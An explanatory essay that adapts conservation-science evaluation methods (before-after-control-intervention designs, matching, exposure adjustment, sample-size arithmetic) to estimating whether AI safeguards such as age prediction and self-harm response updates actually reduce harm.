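# Using matched unprotected comparisons to estimate whether AI safeguards reduce harm

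## What the comparison is and why it is needed

A nature reserve, or protected area, is land or water where the law restricts activities such as clearing, hunting and building. Conservation scientists want to know how much wildlife and habitat a reserve has saved. They can't learn this from the reserve alone, because nobody can observe the same place over the same years without protection. Apart from running an experiment, their best option is to compare how protected sites and similar unprotected sites changed after protection began.

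A similar gap exists in artificial intelligence (AI). Safeguards are measures, such as filters, refusal rules, age checks and access restrictions, that are meant to prevent harm once people are using an AI system. After a developer adds one, harm may fall or stay low for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Conservation has a large literature on this kind of problem, while AI has only a few studies, so the method is easier to learn from reserves first.

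### Why a healthy reserve proves little

Governments rarely put reserves on the land that farmers and loggers want most. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested the reserve networks of 147 countries and found that most are biased towards higher, steeper land farther from roads and cities. More networks were biased towards poor farmland than away from it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forest on a steep slope far from any road will probably survive with or without a park, so a visitor who finds it intact may give the park too much credit.

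Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro (2015), in *Making parks make a difference*, call such reserves residual because they cover the areas that extractive industries have least use for. Their definition of impact, adapted from programme evaluation, is the difference between a protected area's actual state and the state it would be in without protection. That unprotected state is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it directly, so every estimate of impact depends on a stand-in for it.

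Impact in this sense differs from the figures that conservation agencies usually report, such as money spent, hectares protected or the state of wildlife inside the boundary. A government can raise its hectare count by enlarging reserves that nobody threatens. Pressey and colleagues warn that pursuing the international target of protecting 17% of land, without also setting objectives for avoiding losses, could do nothing for threatened species or even leave them worse off.

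Placement can also make an effective programme look ineffective. In *Money for Nothing?*, Ferraro and Pattanayak (2006) discuss a study that found no direct correlation between the success of African reserves and conservation education or benefits for neighbouring communities. They object that organisations tend to try such schemes where human pressure on the land is already high. A comparison with reserves under low pressure then understates what the schemes achieved. The direction of the error depends on why people chose those places, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by marking down every favourable result by a standard amount.

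Remoteness is the textbook confounder here, a factor that affects both where the intervention takes place and the outcome. Choosing reserve sites at random would remove the link between remoteness and protection, but Schleicher, Eklund and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical matching for conservation science*, consider random assignment seldom feasible, or even desirable, for ethical, logistical and political reasons. Ferraro and Pattanayak saw no reason why conservationists could not randomize payments to landowners or education programmes in small pilots, but they too expected most interventions to go ahead without randomization.

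### Three designs and one wetland

In an invented example, the number of birds counted at a wetland falls from 100 just before it becomes a reserve to 90 some years later. Over the same period, the count at a similar wetland that is never protected falls from 60 to 40.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected wetland | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Unprotected wetland | 60 | 40 | −20 |

An analyst using a before-after design looks only at the protected wetland and reports an effect of −10. This assumes that without protection there would still be 100 birds, so it attributes to the reserve the effects of everything else that happened in those years, such as a drought. Ferraro and Pattanayak give an example where the same mistake can make a programme look better than it is. Suppose Costa Rica starts paying landowners to keep their forest, and deforestation slows. The payments may have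 worked, or the government may have cut its subsidies for clearing land at about the same time. Regression to the mean is a less obvious source of error. If officials protect a wetland just after an unusually good count, the next counts will probably be lower whatever anyone does.

In a control-intervention design, the analyst compares the two wetlands after protection and reports a difference of 90 − 40, or +50. (The "control" is the comparison unit, the site without the intervention.) This design assumes that the wetlands would have held equal numbers if neither had been protected. But the future reserve already had 40 more birds at the start, and the estimate wrongly includes that difference as an effect of protection.

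The before-after-control-intervention design, BACI for short, uses all four counts. The analyst takes the change at the protected wetland and subtracts the change at the unprotected one:

$$(90-100)-(40-60) = -10+20 = +10$$

Wauchope, Amano and colleagues call this formula the BACI contrast in *Evaluating Impact Using Time-Series Data*, and economists call it difference-in-differences. The unprotected wetland lost 20 birds. If the protected wetland had also lost 20, it would now have 80, but it has 90. The reserve therefore saved 10 birds, even though its count fell.

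BACI still gives a wrong estimate when something other than protection changes only one of the wetlands. If a new dam dries out the unprotected wetland during the study, birds will leave it, and the analyst will mistake the resulting difference in bird numbers for an effect of the reserve. BACI assumes that without protection, both wetlands would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is called parallel trends, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that similar changes in earlier years do not prove it.

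### How much the choice of design alters the answer

The three designs often disagree when applied to real bird data. In *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps*, Wauchope, Jones and colleagues assembled counts from 1,506 protected areas and 3,343 unprotected sites, covering 27,055 populations (a population being one species at one site). They classed the effect of protection on each population as positive, negative or undetectable under each design the data allowed. In their main analysis, the before-after result differed from the BACI result for 37% of populations, and the control-intervention result differed from it for 50%. Of the populations that protection seemed to have harmed in the control-intervention comparison, 92% showed either no detectable effect or a positive one under BACI. Of those it seemed to have helped, 57% did not show a benefit under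 BACI.

The control-intervention design disagreed with BACI even though the researchers had already matched each protected population to unprotected ones that were similar on the characteristics they measured. These percentages measure disagreement with BACI, which is itself an estimate. The data also had a gap that no choice of design could fill. People tend to stop counting at wetlands that lose all their birds, so the comparison sites leave out the places that fared worst, and the estimates miss the benefit of any reserve that prevented such a collapse.

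Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020) estimated the size of the bias in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*. They took 49 environmental datasets with before and after measurements for both groups, and discarded parts of each to mimic the simpler designs. For example, discarding the control group turns a BACI dataset into a before-after one. They then fitted a statistical model to the resulting estimates. In the non-randomized datasets, the bias of before-after estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.65, on a scale where the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.70, so the bias can be large enough to obscure the effect. The standard deviation of the bias was 0.09 for control-intervention estimates and 0.02 for BACI estimates using the subtraction above.

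Before-after designs seem to belong last in that ranking, but the gap between the other two designs is less certain because their uncertainty ranges overlap. The model also assumes that each design's errors average out to zero across datasets, which nobody can check without randomized experiments. The datasets came from researchers who had chosen BACI, perhaps because they expected confounders. Still, most conservation studies use weaker designs. Only 23% of the 4,260 in the same paper's survey used BACI or a randomized design.

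### The same reasoning in symbols

A unit is anything that may or may not receive the intervention. Each unit has two possible outcomes, a treated outcome if it gets the intervention and an untreated outcome if it does not. The protected wetland's treated outcome is 90 birds. Its untreated outcome is the number of birds that would be there today without the reserve, which no one can count.

The notation in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) is standard. Write $Y(1)$ for a unit's treated outcome and $Y(0)$ for its untreated outcome, let $Z$ equal 1 for units that received the intervention and 0 for the rest, and let $Y$ be the outcome that actually occurred. $E$ stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among units with". The effect on the treated is then the average difference the intervention made to the units that received it:

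$$\tau_T = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid Z=1]$$

A control-intervention comparison yields something else, namely $E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]$. Treated units display their treated outcomes and untreated units their untreated ones, so this equals $E[Y(1)\mid Z=1]-E[Y(0)\mid Z=0]$. Subtract and add the missing quantity $E[Y(0)\mid Z=1]$, and it splits in two:

$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}_{\text{observed difference}}=\tau_T+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid Z=1]-E[Y(0)\mid Z=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

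The observed difference is the effect on the treated plus selection bias, the gap there would have been between the two groups if neither had been treated. This identity holds for any data. If the wetland's untreated outcome is 80, the observed difference of 50 consists of an effect of 10 (90 − 80) and a selection bias of 40 (80 − 40). The BACI analyst cannot see the 80 either, and uses the extra pair of counts only to estimate the selection bias from the gap before protection, 100 − 60. This works only if the gap would have stayed the same without protection.

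Randomization removes the second term, selection bias, on average, because a lottery assigns units without regard to how they would have fared. Without randomization, selection bias can be arbitrarily large, according to the textbook. Collecting more data doesn't remove it. Christie and colleagues divide the error of any estimate into design bias, modelling bias and statistical noise, and a larger sample reduces only the noise. An AI developer with a billion recorded conversations can therefore produce an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

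The effect on the treated also covers only the units that got the intervention, so a government cannot infer from the 10 birds saved at one wetland what it would gain by protecting the other.

### Developers choose where safeguards go

In AI, the developer usually decides which models, products and countries get a safeguard, and when, much as a government chooses sites for reserves. Developers make similar choices about evaluation regimes, which are standing requirements or practices of testing, auditing or monitoring AI systems, wherever the law lets them. The question is how far anyone can tell from the pattern of these choices whether the safeguard or the testing reduced harm.

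OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a typical case. In January 2026, the company was introducing a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and similar material on accounts it estimates to be under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use. OpenAI applied the system to its consumer plans but scheduled the European Union rollout for some weeks later, citing regional requirements.

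An analyst who compares the restricted accounts with the others could find more harm on the restricted ones even if the safeguard works well. Teenagers may run into trouble more often than adults to begin with, and the patterns of use that trigger the restrictions may also be associated with risky conversations. Community schemes similarly look poor when organisations try them in the places under most pressure.

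Voluntary schemes can cause the opposite error. *What is a unit of nature?*, a paper on the market in biodiversity credits, describes how conservation incentives tend to attract the landowners who give up least by joining, many of whom would have kept their land intact anyway. Similarly, a developer might submit its most cautious product for an outside audit, and low harm in audited products would then be partly due to that caution. The evidence about landowners makes this worry reasonable by analogy, but it cannot show how strongly AI developers select in this way.

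The elements of the conservation design carry over to AI as follows, each with a weak point.

| Conservation | AI equivalent | Where the likeness is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A model, product, country, user group or developer | A wetland stays where it is, while developers replace models within months and users move between products. |
| Protection | A safeguard or an evaluation regime | Developers often release a safeguard together with a new model, and an audit prevents nothing until somebody acts on its findings. |
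| Habitat loss | Harm from using the system | Satellites record forest clearance inside and outside reserves alike, while most records of harmful conversations sit with the developer. |
| Unprotected site | A similar unit without the safeguard or regime | The waterbird researchers had 3,343 unprotected sites to draw on, while a developer that switches a filter on everywhere at once leaves no comparison unit among its own products. |

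The measurement problem in the third row also arises in conservation. According to *What is a unit of nature?*, evaluators of forest carbon projects can build good counterfactuals because detailed data on forest change exist for land inside and outside the projects. Satellites don't provide such data for most other aspects of biodiversity, and collecting them on the ground would cost too much. As a result, few biodiversity credit schemes use control sites, and those that do rely on a single measurement. Measuring harm from AI systems is more like measuring these other aspects of biodiversity than measuring forest cover.

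## Defining the harm, the exposure and the unit of comparison

An analyst who studies an AI safeguard has to decide what to compare, which events to count as harm and how to adjust for the amount of use, and each choice limits the others. For instance, a death matters more than a bad answer from a chatbot, but deaths are far rarer, and a comparison based on only a handful of them may miss even a large effect.

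### Choosing the unit

An analyst could study the same safeguard by comparing models, product surfaces, countries, accounts or developers. A product surface is a place where people use a model, such as a phone app, a website or the interface that other companies build on.

| Unit | How many exist | How separate they are | Can anyone trace harm to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dozens in wide use | Models from one developer often share training data and safeguards. | The developer can, from its logs. Outsiders usually cannot. |
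| Product surface | A few per developer | The same people use several, often with the same model behind them. | Often, because victims and reporters tend to know the product's name. |
| Country | Fewer than 200 | Fairly separate, though users can disguise their location. | Usually, since most records show where the harm happened. |
| Account | Hundreds of millions | One person may hold several, and accounts in one place share the same news and school holidays. | The developer can. Outsiders depend on users or families who release conversations. |
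| Developer | A few dozen of any size | They compete for the same users and copy one another's safeguards. | Usually, if the product carries the developer's name. |

Accounts look like the obvious choice because there are so many, but their number can mislead. Suppose a developer turns on a filter in one country and leaves it off in the next. Every account in the first country also lives through that country's elections, exams and newspaper stories about chatbots, so the accounts do not provide independent evidence. If any two accounts in a country have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, then $m$ accounts carry only as much information about the country's average as

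$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.001, a million accounts are worth about 1,000, and adding another million hardly helps. The populations in the waterbird study likewise shared a much smaller number of sites.

Conservation scientists face this problem when they divide a satellite image into units. *Goldilocks and the Raster Grid* describes evaluations that used 30-metre pixels, 5-kilometre squares or political districts, and tests how the choice of unit affects the estimates, using a protected area in Mexico and a simulated programme. The estimates were biased when the units were too small or too large relative to the unit at which people made decisions, and they generally understated the effect. Merging small units into larger ones made the bias worse when the analyst recorded treatment as yes or no. The same could happen with AI if a filter covers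 a third of the accounts in a country and the analyst labels the whole country "treated", because the two-thirds without the filter would dilute the estimated effect.

The decision about who gets the safeguard is a good guide to the unit of comparison, though one safeguard can involve more than one such decision. OpenAI's age-prediction system restricts some accounts and not others, which suggests comparing accounts. The company also launched it later in the European Union than elsewhere, which suggests comparing countries. Comparing countries gives far fewer units, but the launch date did not depend on how any particular teenager had been using ChatGPT.

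For anyone outside the company, traceability often determines the unit of comparison. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 incidents, observes that outsiders generally cannot tell which model a system involved in harm was using. Hoffmann gives the example of an insurance company that runs a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a newspaper will probably name the insurer. An outside analyst comparing models would then miss the case or assign it to the wrong model.

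### From the model's answer to the injury

Possible outcomes range from what the model produces, to what the user does next, to injury in the world. For a safeguard for users who talk about suicide, the most immediate outcome is whether the model's answer was acceptable. A later outcome is whether the user called a helpline or kept asking about methods, and the most distant outcomes are self-harm and death.

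Developers mostly publish the nearest kind. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) report the results, including several measures of improvement for self-harm and suicide.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Fall in bad answers |
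|---|---|---|
| Answers in real use that fell short of its guidelines | Earlier in the rollout | About 65% |
| Failures on over 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically (23% to 9%) | The August 2025 version of GPT-5 | About 61% |
| Answers that broke its content policy on suicidal intent, in a different test (12.6% to 6.7%) | The August 2025 version | About 47% |
| Answers that broke its content policy on self-harm instructions (19.5% to 11.0%) | The August 2025 version | About 44% |
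| Undesired answers as judged by clinicians (630 in the sample) | The older GPT-4o | 52% |

All five point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But the size of the improvement depends on what OpenAI counted as a bad answer, which is partly subjective. Across the mental-health topics, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model could improve faster at satisfying the guides than at helping people.

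None of the five measures records what happened to anyone afterwards. A user who gets a helpline number may ring it, ignore it or ask another company's chatbot the same question. If many users ask another chatbot, the rate of bad answers on ChatGPT will fall by more than the rate of self-harm.

A convenient measure may not track the harm an evaluator wants to study. Satellites record tree cover easily, so international agreements use forest area to track forest wildlife. *Below the canopy* (Green, McRae and colleagues, 2020) assembled counts for 455 populations of vertebrates that live only in forests and estimated an average decline of 53% between 1970 and 2014. It found little evidence that changes in tree cover had a consistent effect on these animals worldwide, whereas hunting and other exploitation clearly harmed them. A reserve could keep all its trees while hunters emptied it, and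 an evaluator who had only tree cover data could not detect the loss. Measurement error may partly explain why the study found so little evidence of a consistent effect, since its two satellite datasets agreed only weakly about where tree cover had changed (a correlation of 0.17).

Outcomes at the far end of the scale can be hard to attribute or count. Hoffmann counts something as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour, and a court may take years to examine that link when a suicide follows thousands of messages. Some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's friendships, rarely happen as separate, countable events. Near outcomes are plentiful and quick to collect, so a sensible study would use them for its main estimate and check whether the rarer outcomes move in the same direction.

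### Why raw incident counts mislead

Much of the public evidence on AI harm comes from databases of news reports, partly because the law requires incident reports for few systems. A rising count in such a database could mean that AI is getting more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out to separate these. They define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which might mean conversations, users or miles driven. In symbols,

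$$R = E \times h \times p$$

where $R$ is the number of recorded harms, $E$ is exposure, $h$ is harm per unit of exposure and $p$ is the share of harms that somebody records. A safeguard is meant to reduce $h$. It may also change the other two.

With counts, analysts usually compare proportional changes, so division replaces the subtraction from the wetland example. Let T stand for the treated group, C for the comparison group, and 1 and 2 for before and after. The BACI comparison of recorded harms is then

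$$\frac{R_{T2}/R_{T1}}{R_{C2}/R_{C1}}=\frac{E_{T2}/E_{T1}}{E_{C2}/E_{C1}}\times\frac{h_{T2}/h_{T1}}{h_{C2}/h_{C1}}\times\frac{p_{T2}/p_{T1}}{p_{C2}/p_{C1}}$$

An analyst who knows the exposure can divide out the first factor. The last factor cancels only if recording changed by the same proportion in both groups. More press interest in chatbots might change recording this way if it covers all of them equally, but a safeguard that includes better detection will not, because it raises $p$ only in the treated group.

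Suppose a product causes 100 harms a month and its developer detects 20 of them. A new monitoring system reduces the harms to 50 and detects 60% of those. The developer now records 30 harms a month, up from 20, even though actual harm has halved. A comparison group without the new monitoring does not correct this error.

The opposite error can occur in vaccine trials. Wei, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, showed that a vaccine looks more effective than it is if the diagnostic test misses a larger share of infections among vaccinated people. If the test's detection rate in the vaccine group is 90% of its rate in the placebo group, a vaccine that prevents 50% of cases will appear to prevent 55%. A filter could also look more effective than it is if users learned to phrase dangerous requests so that the developer's detector missed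 them.

A change in detection can distort a count of reported harm, as reports of suspected child sexual exploitation show. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives these reports from the public and from technology companies. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and had removed and reported 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos. After human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6% of its reports were false alarms and retracted them, leaving 4,376 confirmed. Without Amazon's reports, the total still rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2025, rather than twenty-two-fold, and NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct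 victims of AI-generated abuse material in those two years. But an analyst who used the raw total to measure harm would have wrongly associated Amazon's precaution with a much larger increase.

Better data exist for driverless cars, and they show how adjusting for exposure can reverse a trend. Mengesha and colleagues used crash counts from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but they estimated that the distance driven grew from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

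Some of that fall may have come from new reporting rules. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, they took effect on 16 June 2025, in the middle of the second period. They introduced a property-damage threshold for less severe driverless-car crashes and stopped most duplicate reports of the same crash. Both changes would lower the count even if the cars drove exactly as before, and the calculation by Mengesha and colleagues does not correct for them. NHTSA also warns that manufacturers with better data links to their vehicles may report more crashes simply because they hear of more, which can make their cars look more dangerous than other companies' cars.

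### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Before estimating anything, Mengesha and colleagues define a question with four parts, which they call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In their main case, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

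This precision helps because a small change in the question can change the answer. Most of the highly publicised suicides involved teenagers, and platforms that offer AI characters to talk to are popular with teenagers, so the trend might be different among teenagers alone or on those platforms alone.

They first searched the incident databases. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that summarised a general pattern, one of them about OpenAI's own statement on users with suicidal thoughts. In a similar database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the number of matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained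 for 2024 and three for 2025.

News reports could not supply a total, so the researchers estimated one from other figures. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users and adjusted it for the US share of those users and for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of its active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that percentage to all these users. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's figures to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

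| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The paper inverts the last ratio, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55 where it should have 1.7/3 (3/1.7 is 1.76). The error doesn't change the conclusion that, by these estimates, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "Mitigating" and describe it as a sign that existing safeguards are working.

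The numbers don't support that interpretation, because the decline in harm per conversation was an input to the calculation. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% that the researchers assumed, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of their three assumed rates, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each month. The assumed decline came from OpenAI's own before-after figures, which had no comparison group. The largest assumed drop, from 60% to 20%, also coincides with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so even for ChatGPT alone nobody could separate the effect of a particular safeguard from that of a new model.

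OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad answers, and it cautioned that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Applying these rates to all conversations about self-harm probably overstates the number of bad responses in both years. A stable bias cancels out when one period is divided by another, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, but hard test cases and ordinary conversations may not have improved by the same proportion. Estimates of the improvement on hard cases also differ. Going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%, whereas OpenAI's clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. With the clinicians' figure and roughly the same growth in users, the estimated fall in harm per conversation between the two years would be something like 20–30% instead of 44%.

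Other companies' chatbots might have served as the missing comparison units, because only OpenAI made the October update. But Google, the second-largest provider, had published no equivalent data by May 2026. The calculation fills this gap by applying OpenAI's rates to every provider, as if all chatbots in the country had improved in the same months. This removes the contrast that a BACI analyst would want to measure.

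Mengesha and colleagues account for uncertainty by allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their classifier then gave a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating", the label for cases where harm per conversation also rose. The same factors imply a 95% range of about 0.18 to 1.7 for the ratio. The method seems useful for tracking trends with poor data and for showing when the data are too poor.

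### How many events a comparison needs

Even perfect records leave the play of chance. If harms occur independently at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. For two groups with $c_1$ and $c_0$ events, the variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is approximately, as Wei and colleagues derive it,

$$\frac{1}{c_1}+\frac{1}{c_0}$$

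This formula does not include exposure, so a count of ten harms is equally noisy whether it comes from a thousand conversations or a billion. The deduplicated OECD cases, one in 2024 and three in 2025, give a variance of 1 + 1/3, so the 95% interval for the change in the number of cases runs from a fall of about 70% to a 29-fold rise.

An analyst can use the formula before a study to calculate how many events it needs. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires the logarithm of the true ratio to lie about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The logarithm of one half is −0.693, so detecting a halving requires a standard error of at most 0.693/2.8, or 0.247, and a variance of at most 0.061. If the untreated group has $n$ events and the treated group has equal exposure, a safeguard that halves the rate leaves $n/2$ events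 in the treated group. The variance is then $1/n+2/n=3/n$, so $n$ must be at least about 49.

A BACI design has four counts, and each adds its own noise. Three of them are untreated: both groups before the safeguard, and the comparison group after it. With equal exposure throughout, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{2}{n}=\frac{5}{n}$$

so each untreated cell needs about 82 events, and the study as a whole about 287 instead of 74. The analyst pays this price for removing the differences that existed between the groups from the start. Smaller effects cost much more.

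| True reduction in harm | Events in the untreated group, comparing after only | Events in each untreated cell, BACI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 82 |
| 30% | 150 | 270 |
| 20% | 355 | 670 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 2,910 |

Road engineers use this kind of arithmetic to plan studies. *Safety Evaluation of Centerline Plus Shoulder Rumble Strips* (Federal Highway Administration, 2015) calculates how much road the agency would have to observe before installing the strips, which are grooves that make a noise when a car drifts out of its lane. Detecting a 20% reduction at Pennsylvania's crash rates would take 512 mile-years (miles of road multiplied by years of observation) for injury crashes and 4,354 for head-on and opposite-direction sideswipe crashes, which are rarer. Both figures work out at about 261 crashes. The number is well below the 670 in the table mainly because the agency required only that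 a 20% reduction be just large enough to reach significance. A study of that size would miss a real 20% reduction about half the time.

The requirements in the table are also minimums, because harms often cluster. One flaw in a model can injure many people in the same week. According to *Sample size issues in time series regressions of counts on environmental exposures*, if the variance of the counts is $\varphi$ times what a Poisson distribution predicts, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\varphi}$. The study then needs $\varphi$ times as many events, so if $\varphi$ is 3, the requirement of 82 events becomes 246.

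None of this is an obstacle for undesired chatbot responses, which Mengesha and colleagues count in millions, but it is a decisive one for catastrophes. Suppose AI systems without a certain safeguard would cause a kind of disaster once a decade in each of two groups. To detect that the safeguard halved that rate, a BACI design would need about eight centuries of data from before the safeguard and another eight from after it.

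A perfect safeguard would be easier to detect, but the untreated group would still have to suffer six disasters before the difference was statistically significant, even if nothing else distinguished the two groups. With no events in the treated group, the formula fails because it divides by zero, so the analyst has to use exact probabilities. If the safeguard did nothing and exposure were equal, each disaster would be as likely to strike one group as the other, so the chance of all n disasters striking the untreated group would be (1/2)^n. That is 3.1% for five disasters and 1.6% for six. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% in each direction, so five disasters would not be enough.

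For the same reason, a trial with no disasters is weak evidence. If a developer pilots a safeguard over a million conversations and sees no disaster, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three per million, because when three disasters are expected, none occur about 5% of the time. Over a billion conversations, a rate at that limit would produce about 3,000 disasters.

An analyst can count precursors, such as detailed answers to requests for help with a weapon, or attacks stopped at a late stage. A matched comparison could show that a safeguard halves these precursors. Concluding that it also halves catastrophes requires assuming that the precursors it prevents are as likely to lead to disaster as those it misses. A determined attacker who keeps trying until one request gets through would break that assumption, and an analyst could not detect this from data that contain no catastrophes.

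## Finding out why the safeguard was applied where it was

Collecting more events does not remove selection bias, so before choosing comparison units, an analyst has to find out about the assignment process, meaning how somebody decided which units would get the safeguard and when they would get it.

### Reconstructing the decision

The analyst needs to know who decided, what they knew, when they acted and which of their reasons also affect harm.

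Who chose where to apply a safeguard matters because it limits which other units could have received it. *Creating Protected Areas on Public Lands* (Arriagada, Echeverria and Moya, 2016) examined deforestation in Chile between 1986 and 2011 and tested whether the estimated benefit of reserves changed when they were compared only with public land. According to *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation*, the study found that reserves reduced forest loss by 4–5% over the period relative to private land, but not relative to public land. If an agency can create reserves only on land the state already owns, other public land is the better comparison, and using private land counts the effects of public ownership as effects of the reserve. Similarly, when a developer chooses which of its own products to filter, comparing the filtered product with another company's unfiltered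 one mixes the effect of the filter with the effects of other differences between the companies.

Sometimes several parties decide in turn where to apply a safeguard. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid for work in two Costa Rican national parks between 1993 and 1998, long after the government had begun creating reserves. Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2007), in *Protected Areas and Avoided Deforestation*, estimated that these parks reduced deforestation by 2 to 7 percentage points more than other reserves did between 1986 and 1997, and by at most 2 points more between 1997 and 2005. They warn that the fund may have picked parks that were already succeeding, which would overstate the effect of its money, or that the government may have cut its own spending there, which would understate it. Seven of the eleven years in the earlier period came before the funding, so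 the larger gap in that period is consistent with the parks already doing better before the fund chose them.

Only facts from before the decision can explain why a safeguard was applied where it was. Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, compared protected land with unprotected land at similar distances from roads, but noted that some of the roads may be newer than the reserves. If a reserve prevents roads from being built, comparing it with other roadless land hides part of its effect. Similarly, some people may stop using a chatbot because of a new filter, so an analyst should match chatbots on user numbers from before the filter was added.

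The analyst can then sort the reasons by what they affect. A reason that affects only who gets the safeguard, such as the time a company needs for paperwork in one region, doesn't bias the estimate and may even provide a good comparison. A factor that affects only harm adds noise. Factors that affect both are confounders, and Andam and colleagues point out that matching gives an unbiased answer only if the analyst has included all of them.

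Official explanations may leave some of these factors out. A company is more likely to announce that it added a filter to protect users than that it chose the product where the filter would lose the least money. An analyst can check the explanation by comparing filtered and unfiltered products on price, number of users and past incidents, all measured before the filter was added. Joppa and Pfaff's earlier work on the location of reserves similarly used mapped slopes and distances rather than governments' stated reasons.

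The reason for applying a safeguard may also differ between units. In Colombia, the causes of deforestation and the reasons for placing reserves vary between regions. *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design on estimates of protected area* therefore uses a matching procedure that accounts for this variation. Two AI developers may likewise add the same age check for different reasons, one after a lawsuit and the other as routine policy.

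### How placement changed the estimates for reserves

Most early evaluations of reserves did not account for how the sites were chosen. Andam and colleagues cite a review of 49 assessments, 13 of which covered only land inside the reserves. The other 36 compared deforestation inside and outside, and 32 of those found less inside. The choice of sites alone could have produced that difference.

In Costa Rica, a well-known test case, people cleared more than a million hectares of forest between 1960 and 1997 and protected about 900,000. Researchers had found that the reserves lay largely on land unsuitable for farming, and some argued that the government preferred places with little political opposition. In *Measuring the effectiveness of protected-area networks in reducing deforestation*, Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008) matched protected forest to similar unprotected forest and estimated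 that only about 10% of the protected forest would have disappeared over those years without protection. Their conclusion held up when they tested its sensitivity to unmeasured confounders.

They also found that conventional methods overstate avoided deforestation by over 65%. This agrees with their 2007 report, which described the overestimate as a factor of three or more, if 65% is the share of the conventional estimate that was excess, since two-thirds of a threefold overestimate is excess. If 65% instead means that the conventional estimate was 65% too high, the figures disagree, because that would put the estimate above 16.5% of the protected forest, while a factor of three would put it above 30%.

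Joppa and Pfaff extended the comparison to 147 countries. They randomly sampled 5% of each country's protected land, in one-kilometre squares, and four times as much unprotected land. Then they paired each protected square with the unprotected square most like it in elevation, slope, ecosystem type, suitability for farming and distance to roads and cities. In the global sample, 94% of protected land had natural cover in 2000, against 78% of unprotected land. Matching reduced the gap from 16 percentage points to 4, so three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from the kind of land that governments had protected.

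| Gap in natural land cover in 2000, in percentage points | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Global sample | 16 | 4 |
| Average of 147 countries | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| Same average, weighted by protected area | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| Compared only with land within 10 km of a reserve | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Only reserves created before 1980 (125 countries) | 15.3 | 6.2 |

Land just outside a reserve can differ from the land inside, because the boundary often follows the foot of a mountain. Many analysts had assumed the two were similar, but matching reduced the estimate by more than half even when the comparison was limited to land within 10 km. An AI analyst could make the same mistake by assuming that two products from the same company are similar enough to compare.

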